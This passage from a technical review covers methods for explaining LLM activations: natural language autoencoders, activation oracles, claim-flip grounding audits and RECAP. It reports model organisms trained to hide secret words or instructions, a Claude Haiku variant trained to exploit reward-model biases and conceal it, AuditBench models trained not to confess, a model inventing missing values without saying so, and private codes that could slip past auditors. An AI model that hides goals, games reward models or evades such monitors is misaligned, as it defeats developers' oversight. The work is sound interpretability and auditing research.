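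|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a real improvement, but most of the claims still fail. Flow-NLA mainly stops the rate of false claims from rising during training and does little to remove those already present after the warm start.

It isn't clear why Flow-NLA helps. The argument about conditional means explains how Flow-NLA can reward extra information, but it doesn't predict fewer falsehoods. Suppose a verbalizer can detect that an activation is horizontal but not which way it points. It could accurately write "left or right", or it could pick one at random. The reconstructor would learn to treat either pick as "left or right", so both policies would get the same reward, even though the random pick is false half the time. This applies to both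 Flow-NLA and the standard method, because their rewards depend only on which activations go with which text.

Part of the improvement may come from steadier scoring, which could itself discourage bad patterns in the explanations. Flow-NLA scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent versions, whereas the standard method uses only the current one. Lek and colleagues also caution that they cannot attribute the whole effect to the new reward because their runs differed in other ways.

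### When more training makes explanations less useful

An NLA can also become less useful to an auditor while its reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations each and tested the explanations on several tasks. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 iterations. After that, the NLAs kept improving at revealing a secret word and naming concepts the researchers had injected into the activations, but their scores on identifying a blogger's age group and on the misleading-hint test stayed about level.

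Scores fell for identifying the period in which a piece of prose was written and for mentioning a plausible method behind a maths answer that Qwen had given without written working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information is in the activations but contributes little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with text that contributes more. That text may be quotation from the source. When they gave an NLA the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. The copying didn't noticeably hurt its scores on the auditing tasks, though.

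Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more encouraging results. All five of their main evaluations improved as FVE rose, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classification for Claude Opus 4.6. FVE was a poor guide to which of their three NLAs was best. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the highest score on four of the five evaluations. This comparison is imperfect because the target models differ. Still, researchers deciding when to stop training would do better to use tests that resemble the intended task than to wait for the highest FVE.

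Researchers can also add accuracy to the reward directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more iterations while Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. The explanations became substantially more accurate, and the NLAs got clearly worse only at naming injected concepts.

Applying this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's explanation included made-up references to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised NLA's described a "likely university setting". The supervised explanation contained fewer mistakes because it was less specific. The judge could also check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, so it did not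 discourage invented beliefs or motives.

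## Testing single claims by altering them

A researcher can test whether a reconstruction score depends on one sentence in an explanation by changing what that sentence claims, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting the sentence is simpler, but it also shortens the explanation, which could itself affect the score.

### The claim-flip procedure

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, developed this idea into an audit with five steps:

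1. Pick one specific claim in the explanation, such as "the text mentions King Jungjong".
2. Have a language model change only that claim, for instance by naming a different king, and check that it changed nothing else.
3. Run the reconstructor on the original explanation and on the altered one.
4. Subtract the second reconstruction score from the first.
5. Compare the drop with the noise floor, which is how much the score moves when an edit should make no difference.

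The score in this audit runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect reconstruction:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, and $f$ is the average cosine between rebuilt vectors and activations they don't belong to. If $z$ is the explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with claim $c$ flipped, the grounding of the claim is

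$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if altering it lowers the score by more than a threshold. If flipping the king's name lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.80, the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05. Dingeto put the noise floor at 0.017 because 95% of the flips that should have had no effect moved the score by that much or less.

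The second step is easy to get wrong. One language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It mostly failed by also rewriting the surrounding text, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Dingeto instead used Gemma-4-12B, which made valid edits 99% of the time.

Grounding and truth are separate properties, so a claim can fall into any of four groups:

| | True of the text | False of the text |
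|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The reconstructor uses an accurate claim | The reconstructor uses a false claim |
| Not grounded | The claim is accurate, but the score doesn't depend on it | The claim is a confabulation that doesn't lower the score |

### How many claims the score depends on

Dingeto ran a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text and audited 1,517 specific claims from its explanations. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims (about 32) were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

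The other 98% were not necessarily false, since a true claim may also have no effect on the score. The 2% is also a lower bound on how many claims the reconstructor uses, because the test isn't very sensitive. When Dingeto appended candidate topics to the explanations and ranked them by score, the ranking picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the test will miss many smaller facts too. Repetition could also hide grounding. If an explanation mentions a rabbit four times, changing one mention leaves three others for the reconstructor to use.

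The score depends much more on the general subject than on particular facts. This may be partly because the activation holds few of those facts. On a scale where 0 is chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the general subject. The activation may also hold facts in a form that a linear probe can't read, but the verbalizer probably often supplies a name or date with little basis in the activation.

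### A true account against a close rival

Denamganaï tested the same weakness by comparing two explanations of one activation, the NLA's own and a rival. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the rival by altering a single claim in the original while keeping its length, grammar and style. In one case, it changed only the user's field, from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. A judge then checked whether the meaning had changed and found that it had in about half of the rivals. The original won if the vector the reconstructor built from it was closer to the activation than the vector built from the rival.

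The original explanations had won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other activations. They won 60.2% of comparisons against versions with one altered claim, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with chance, though there may still be a weak response to meaning. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false, the originals won 48% to 51% of the time.

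Geometry explains most of this. Changing one word moved the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, but that vector was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the movement was almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is close enough for angles this small, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error grows by 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for the rivals. An explanation of a different activation increases the error by about 24 degrees. Even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as a false claim in nearly the same words.

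A claim can therefore affect the reconstructor's output without a visible change in the score. To learn whether a claim has any effect, a researcher should also measure how far the rebuilt vector moves. This measurement is the first part of the test Šekrst and Geld propose.

In this experiment, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's explanation was true, which is doubtful for this model. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or did not support 93% of the checkable claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Where the original claim was already false, the test compared two false claims, so about 50% is the right result. The experiment is good evidence that changing one claim hardly affects the score, but weaker evidence about how the score depends on whether a claim is true. A better version would edit only claims that a judge had first confirmed against the conversation.

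Comparing by angle may also discard information. In a separate test, Denamganaï trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output to distinguish original explanations from ones with superficial changes. The probe succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the angle. Nobody has yet tried such a probe on the rivals.

### False words that the reconstructor relies on

Most false claims in the released NLA seem to have little effect on the score. In a more controlled setting, Dingeto found false claims that the reconstruction depended on. The target was a small model trained from scratch on 120,000 stories that all followed one template. Each story gave a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. Dingeto took the activation between the object and the activity, so it could contain only the first three facts.

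In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the NLA's explanation, she was at the market with a mirror and would later paint and find a shell. The explanation scored 0.94. Flipping "Mia", the only correct detail, lowered the score by 0.01. Flipping "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14, while flipping "shell" made no difference.

The activation can't contain the activity, so the verbalizer can't have read "paint" from it. The verbalizer and the reconstructor must have come to use the word as a signal for something else. Dingeto calls this a private code. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, three on the stories and two on a second template about a marketplace. In the affected parts of the explanations, claims were grounded 30 to 80 percentage points more often than they were true.

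A claim that is both grounded and false may be a sign of a private code between the verbalizer and its reconstructor, but it isn't proof, since any reader might find the false word informative. To check, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that never saw the verbalizer's explanations and repeated the flips with it. If "mirror" has a special meaning only within the original pair, changing the word should have little effect on the second reconstructor's output.

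The share of claims in the coded parts that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reconstruction. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly the same result.

The swap is harder to carry out on real text. Dingeto could train the independent reconstructor on descriptions known to be correct, because the template supplied them, but no such descriptions exist for the activations of a large model. A researcher could instead train a second NLA and exchange the reconstructors. The two NLAs might inherit the same false associations if they share warm-start summaries, so each should at least start from summaries by a different writer.

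### Why paraphrasing doesn't reveal these codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their paraphrasing and translation tests to look for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs. They found little sign of any, and the small loss of FVE did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements or cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those edits also remove information, so the larger losses are weak evidence about hidden codes.

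Tests on released Qwen NLAs gave similar results. Denamganaï had a model from outside the NLA pair reword the explanations. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt vector 2.1% as far as switching to a different activation's explanation would have. In Dingeto's tests, explanations kept 89% of their score when paraphrased, 85% with the small grammatical words hidden, and 4% with the content words hidden.

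These results show that the reconstructor doesn't rely on particular phrases, spellings or punctuation, but they don't rule out the private codes. In the story about Mia, the code lies in what the false words mean, so it would probably survive rewording, as would a pattern in Claude's false descriptions. A reconstructor built from a language model should still recognise a mirror when the text calls it a "looking glass" or "miroir".

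Shuffling individual words does more damage. It lowered the score by 15.2% on Denamganaï's scale and left 37% of the score on Dingeto's. Denamganaï suggests that any convention the pair shares concerns word order. That is possible, but word order also carries ordinary meaning, as in "Alice lent Bob a book", so shuffling isn't a clean test for a code. More worryingly, 5% of the rewordings lowered the score by more than 25% even though a judge considered their meaning unchanged, and a person reading them couldn't tell which ones they were.

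It is unclear how common private codes are in NLAs for real models. The templates had only a handful of possible places and objects, so a false word could easily acquire a fixed use. The NLA that learned from Claude's false descriptions shows that false content can support a good score on real text too, but nobody has tested that NLA with an independent reconstructor. Dingeto's audit of the released NLA found few grounded claims of any kind, so codes in single words are probably rare there, but codes could still be spread over a whole explanation.

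The closest test to a reconstructor swap on real models comes from work by Audrey Anurin that Denamganaï cites. Explanations written for one open model remained usable by another model's reconstructor, with a loss equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That loss could come partly from private conventions and partly from differences between the two models.

### Training the target model instead

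Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward without increasing the share of grounded claims in the independent audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage sentences, which changed what the reward counted. Sampling five explanations and keeping the one a judge rated most accurate lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

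Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for true claims, which made its explanations more accurate. Dingeto's conclusion that researchers should train the target model rather than the models that read its activations is therefore too strong as a general rule. But no change to the verbalizer can recover a fact that the activation doesn't contain.

Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), keeps chosen facts in the activation. During training, simple linear classifiers try to read these facts from the target's activations, and the target gets a penalty when they fail:

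$$\min_{\theta, \phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, where $\theta$ are the target's parameters. The second is the classifiers' error in reading the facts $y$ from the activation $h(\theta)$, where $\phi$ are the classifiers' parameters and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The target and the classifiers could adapt to each other, as a verbalizer and a reconstructor can, so Dingeto measured every result with new probes trained afterwards.

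RECAP worked almost perfectly on the template stories. The new probes recovered the chosen facts without error, and newly trained NLAs stated them correctly and developed no codes. For Mia, the explanation now included the forest and the compass, and flipping either one lowered the score by more than 0.3. The explanations still contained invented activities and endings, which the activation can't contain. Of those claims, 88% were false, but the reconstructor no longer relied on them.

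The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small open model that had already been trained on ordinary text. Dingeto trained it further so that its activations would show which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. New probes could then detect these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from about 0.8 without RECAP. The NLA improved much less. Its claims that a word had appeared were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. They were still grounded more often than they were true, so RECAP had not removed the false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap between what the probes could detect and what the explanations stated correctly.

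The effect on prediction depends on how many words the model has to keep readable. For 64 words, the prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. This increase in loss was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 13% to 18% less probability. The benefit fades if training continues without the classifiers. Most of it was gone after 250 steps, but using the classifiers on every tenth step preserved much of it.

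With RECAP, an auditor can check each claim in an explanation with a probe. Dingeto tested how well this check withstands tampering by replacing true words in the explanations with whichever false word kept the reconstruction score highest. These edits avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused, so the score was nearly useless for catching them. A probe on the RECAP model still separated the false words from true ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

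This protection covers only the facts chosen in advance. For common words just outside the chosen 64, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary one. RECAP also can't help with a finished model unless its developer trains it further. Even a fact that a probe can read may play no part in the model's behaviour. In Dingeto's experiments, patching the activations hardly changed what the model did.

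RECAP needs correct labels during training, which is the main obstacle to using it for the claims that matter most to auditors. A program can label whether a word appeared in the last 64 tokens, but not whether a model suspects it is being tested or intends to mislead a grader.

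## Checking explanations against planted information

Researchers can get labels for a model's hidden beliefs and goals by planting them. For example, if they train a model to keep the word "moon" secret, they can mark an explainer correct only if it reports "moon". This lets them check explanations of secrets, motives and causes that they can't check against the prompt.

Planted information is an imperfect check on an explanation because researchers know what they put into the model, but not whether the model was using it at the token they chose to explain. If the explainer misses a planted word such as "moon", it may have misread the activation, or the activation may not have contained it.

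### Ways to plant an answer

Most tests use fine-tuning to plant a secret, some facts or a goal in a model. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for study. The planted information is stored in the model's weights, so it can affect activations even on prompts that never mention it.

Researchers can also inject a concept directly. They compute a vector that stands for the concept and add it to the target's activations while the target reads an unrelated text. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the vector for a word $c$ is

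$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_c$$

Here $h_c$ is the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about $c$", $\bar{h}$ is the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns, and $\alpha$ sets the injection strength. Researchers can choose the exact layer, position and strength of the injection, but the resulting state is artificial because the text did not produce it.

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and design its inputs so that researchers know what caused an answer. For example, they can ask a question with and without a misleading hint and see whether the answer changes. The templated stories that Dingeto used to test single claims also work this way, since the template fixes the facts. These tests involve the most natural activations, but they cover only causes that researchers can add to or remove from the input.

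### The Taboo secret word

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced Taboo models, the best-known example of models with a planted secret. Based on a party game, these models give hints about a secret word but never say it, even when the user guesses it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model has to work it out from the hints.

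*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two other kinds of secret. Each model in one set behaves as if the user is a woman, or as if the user is a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another model receives an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing it. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the hidden knowledge. The fine-tuned models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt, and far better than ordinary models without it.

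Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on all three kinds. They used 20 Taboo models built on Gemma-2-9B, each with its own secret word. Each model processed a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the oracle received the activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The researchers had trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma, so its training data included none from models with secrets.

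The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. It identified the user's gender 97% of the time, where chance is 50%. Prompting the model also worked well, and Cywiński and colleagues' best method was to write the start of a message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this kind of method on the secret word and the gender but did worse on the encoded instruction.

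Some of the misses behind the oracle's 21% score may be correct readings of activations that don't contain the secret word. The Taboo model has certainly learned the word, but the prompts ask for it outright, and Cywiński and colleagues point out that the model can refuse such a request without representing the word at all.

Accuracy also depends on which activations the oracle receives. In their main test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the activations from the whole prompt, but it did better with a single activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. For an oracle trained only on the system-prompt data, this change raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%. Their oracles also did better with activations from halfway through the target model than from three quarters of the way through, the reverse of what Torrielli and colleagues found with a newer Qwen model. Bazzani and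 Mossing found that the best layer can depend on the secret word. For "snow", "ship", "moon" and three others, their NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on.

An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose the layer and token by seeing which ones give the right answer. An explainer's score with the layer and token chosen in advance is therefore a fairer estimate of what it can do in practice.

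### Fine-tuned facts and hidden propensities

Li and colleagues found that explainers did very badly at reporting shuffled facts about invented people. Karvonen and colleagues built a version of this test with 100 invented people, such as Ahmed Hassan, who comes from Italy and likes cricket. The target again read only the person's name, and the oracle had to supply the facts.

For the open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its training differed in several ways, so comparing it with the others means little. Because the facts were shuffled, guessing from the name doesn't help, so the gain over the untrained copies is decent evidence that the oracles extracted something the targets had learned.

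The 14% figure is harder to judge because nobody knows how much of the information was available. The targets could answer more than 80% of open questions about these people, but they got only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts right, barely better than chance. Knowledge this brittle may not show up in the activations when the model has read only a name. However, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets on the yes/no questions, so they may have had access to information that the targets could not reliably use in that format.

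The same researchers also tested whether an oracle could reveal a harmful propensity. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. They gave each model a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, so that the joke would largely cancel out and the effect of the fine-tuning would remain. An agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning.

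A grader scored the hypotheses from 1 to 5. Those produced with the oracle averaged 2, level with an existing method designed for comparing two models and slightly ahead of conversation alone. A score of 2 means that the agent identified roughly the right subject, such as finance. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the highest achievable score, because only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But a hypothesis could score 3 by naming the subject and hinting that something was off about it, and these models still gave bad advice within their subjects. The result shows that the oracle can help identify what a model was trained on, but it is much weaker evidence that an oracle can detect a harmful propensity.

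### Auditing a model that exploits reward-model biases

The most ambitious test of an NLA against planted information used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers first trained the variant on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's responses during training. Some biases were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the variant to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

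Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied the agent's tools. To succeed, the agent had to report not just the model's odd habits but also that the model knew they exploited documented biases in reward models. In earlier work on this model, success had depended on access to its training data. Agents had succeeded with sparse autoencoders trained on data that included the Oxford documents, and failed with ones trained on other data. Using a tool like that may just amount to searching for incriminating documents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on generic text.

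Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. Their features revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

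At a success rate of 12% to 15%, most runs still fail. If an auditor ran the agent ten times and each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one report would be right in about three audits out of four. But the auditor would also have eight or nine wrong reports and would need a way to identify the right one.

Whether the concept appeared in the explanations depended on the layer. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model often included particular habits but never the concept of reward-model bias. An auditor of a new model would not have had earlier research to guide the choice of layer. Using the later layer, the auditor might have concluded that the model had many quirks but no common motive.

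The verbalizer may also have supplied part of its answer from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the planted model, as they would in a real audit, so those weights contained the Oxford paper. The verbalizer could have recognised a chocolate omelette in the activation and added the link to reward models itself. The failure at the later layer counts against this, because a verbalizer that started from the same weights could have made the same link there. A cleaner test would start the NLA from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the planted model. The Taboo results suggest that explainers often still work on fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained on.

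The NLA gave no benefit when agents could search only the early training data. That data contained the invented documents, and a search for "reward model" usually found them almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA raised their win rate.

### Injecting 58 concepts

Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs with vectors for 58 concepts, each computed from 64 pairs of passages. They added a vector at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed ordinary web pages. The NLA then explained the resulting activations at layer 24, and a judge decided whether each explanation was noticeably about the concept. In the main test, the added vector was as long as a typical activation, which is a strong intervention.

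They had picked layer 12 because injecting there steered the model's own writing most effectively. They also dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly describes checking that a "cat" vector made the model bring up cats before using it in any experiment. Without this check, an explainer could be marked wrong for missing a concept that the vector never planted.

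The NLA named the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24. At layer 12 the vector has just been inserted, so naming it is close to translating a single vector. By layer 24, the model has had twelve layers in which it could use, change or weaken the concept. The NLA may therefore be accurate when it doesn't name the concept at layer 24, since little of the concept may be left.

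Experiments in which models report on their own injected concepts, without an explainer, use controls worth copying. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers injected a concept into models while the models processed an image. Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept in 34.7% of trials, and reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials that had none.

Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials with a concept, 9% of trials with a random vector and none without an injection, but it named the right concept only 3.3% of the time. When researchers injected the concept and just asked for the first word that came to mind, the model produced the right word 8.7% of the time. So it could detect an injection but not identify the concept, since ordinary steering was enough to account for the few it named correctly. An explainer should likewise get separate scores for detecting planted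 information and for identifying it.

Researchers can also test whether the wording of a question influences the answer more than the activation does. The protocol in *Steering Awareness* (2025) injects one concept while the question suggests another, and counts the answer as correct only if the model names the injected concept and rejects the suggested one. Researchers could test activation oracles the same way.

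### Removing a hint to find the cause of an answer

An auditor often wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing made a simple version of this problem with multiple-choice questions. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last.

To find out whether the square caused a wrong answer, they ran the last question five times with the misleading square and five times without it. If Qwen chose the marked option with the square and answered correctly without it, the square had influenced the answer. If Qwen gave the same wrong answer with and without the square, it had made no difference. They dropped questions on which Qwen didn't give the same answer at least four times out of five. This left 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

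A judge then read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the misleading square and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. The score was the AUC of these estimates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up, but they asked whether the marked options were correct, which is a fact about the text. This test asked whether Qwen would have answered differently without the hint, which is a fact about its behaviour that no single transcript contains.

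This is a good criterion because it comes from an experiment and not from anyone's interpretation. Its link to the explanation is weaker, because Qwen hasn't answered yet when it reaches the square, so the activation there may not show whether it will follow the hint. This could be one reason scores on this test stopped improving early in training.

The judge also received 48 other explanations, labelled by whether the hint had mattered, so it could learn how the two groups differed. This makes the score sensitive to faint signals, but it also lets an NLA score above chance without stating that the hint had an effect. For example, if the hint worked more often on law questions than on physics questions, an explanation that mentioned only the subject would help the judge.

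The researchers also tested whether explanations reveal that a model has invented information. They gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or checking a status, that were missing information it needed to complete them. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the missing value without disclosing it. Some explanations of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without an invention, about 1% of explanations wrongly indicated one. However, results varied so much between NLAs trained with different seeds that the researchers did not use the test to compare training methods.

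The criterion in this test shows that the value was invented, but not that Qwen represented it as invented. When an explanation doesn't mention that the value was invented, the NLA may have missed this, or Qwen may have written the value without representing it as false.

### A protocol for planted tests

Before scoring explanations, researchers should check the model's behaviour to confirm that the information was planted successfully, as Cywiński and colleagues did. The following steps then help interpret a hit or a miss.

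1. *Confirm with a probe that the plant is present where the explainer reads.* For the secret word "moon", researchers could train a probe on ordinary texts that are and aren't about the moon, and apply it to the Taboo model at the chosen layer and token. A probe trained to tell the "moon" model from other Taboo models would be a poor substitute, because it could rely on any trace that fine-tuning left behind. If the probe finds the word and the explainer doesn't, the explainer has missed something. If neither finds it, the case tells us little, since the word could be absent or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

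2. *Run the unplanted model on the same prompts.* This gives the rate of false alarms. When Cywiński and colleagues extracted information from the original models in the same way, it didn't help an auditor guess the secrets, and sometimes it misled the auditor. The exception was the encoded instruction, because ordinary Llama can already decode some Base64. Models with a different plant are a useful second control, because they have also been through fine-tuning. For an injection test, the equivalent controls are no vector and a random vector of the same length.

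3. *Vary the strength.* An explainer that really detects the plant should report it more often as the plant gets stronger, and hardly ever when the strength is zero. The most informative range is where a probe can detect the plant but the target's own output doesn't yet reveal it, because above that range an auditor could simply read the output. With a fine-tuned plant, researchers can vary the strength by testing copies saved at different points in the training.

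4. *Keep the plant out of the explainer's training data.* Otherwise the explainer may know the answer before it sees an activation. This covers the warm-start summaries and the weights the explainer starts from, as the Haiku audit shows. Researchers should also choose question wordings, layers and tokens using one set of plants and report results on another.

A test can be too easy if the model was trained only on conversations related to its secret. In an early draft of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models this way. Methods that read activations then worked unrealistically well on Taboo, because the narrow training had biased the model's activations towards the secret on every prompt. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

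### Why most alarms can be false

The share of planted cases that an explainer detects is its sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of unplanted cases in which it reports the plant anyway. An auditor needs to know something else, which is how likely a report is to be true. This is the report's predictive value, and it also depends on the prevalence, or how common the trait is among the cases examined:

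$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose an explainer detects deception with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1% of a model's transcripts involve deception. Among 10,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the explainer flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. Of the 575 flagged transcripts, only 80, or about 14%, are deceptive.

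The same explainer would look excellent in a typical planted test, where half the cases contain planted information. The table shows the predictive value at 80% sensitivity.

| Share of cases with the trait | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 21% |

For rare traits, lowering the false-alarm rate improves predictive value far more than raising sensitivity does. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 1% prevalence, even perfect sensitivity would raise predictive value only from 14% to 17%.

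Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many unplanted cases. Gemma's 3 false alarms in 972 trials give a rate of 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. At 1% prevalence and Gemma's sensitivity of 34.7%, the predictive value would be 53% with the lower rate and 28% with the higher. A study with no false alarms in 100 cases can't rule out a rate of 3%.

Reading more activations from a transcript raises the chance of a false alarm. If each explanation has a 1% chance of a false alarm and an auditor reads 50 from every transcript, about 39% of honest transcripts will produce at least one, assuming independent errors. Researchers should therefore measure false alarms for the auditor's whole procedure.

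An auditor can reduce errors by accepting an answer only when repeated samples agree, but this lowers sensitivity. On a Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The auditor would lose about three fifths of the correct answers. Every model in the test had a secret, so the 94.3% doesn't measure how often the answers would agree on a word when there was no secret.

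A predictive value of 14% may still be enough to decide which transcripts to read closely, but it is not enough to conclude that a model deceived its developers.

### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

Planted tests are useful to auditors only if detecting a planted trait is something like detecting a natural one. The largest comparison of planting methods is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

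An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. Its success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

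Tools that use activations, including activation oracles, were especially sensitive to how the information was planted. On the easiest group of models, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% with ordinary conversation to 46.9% on average. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A researcher who used only one planting method could have concluded that these tools help or that they hurt, depending on the method.

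Activation oracles had one striking success. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 of 16 without. But this was one of 12 models the researchers had used to develop and tune their tools, so the result probably overstates how well an oracle would do on an unfamiliar model. Allowing the agent ten guesses also rewards correct detections without penalising false alarms.

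Natural traits are probably harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a trait that emerges over long and varied training may be more spread out. Planted traits also tend to come with ready-made descriptions. The Haiku variant was trained on documents that named and explained reward-model bias, so a verbalizer only had to find a phrase that the model already associated with its behaviour. A model that developed such a motive naturally might have no phrase for it.

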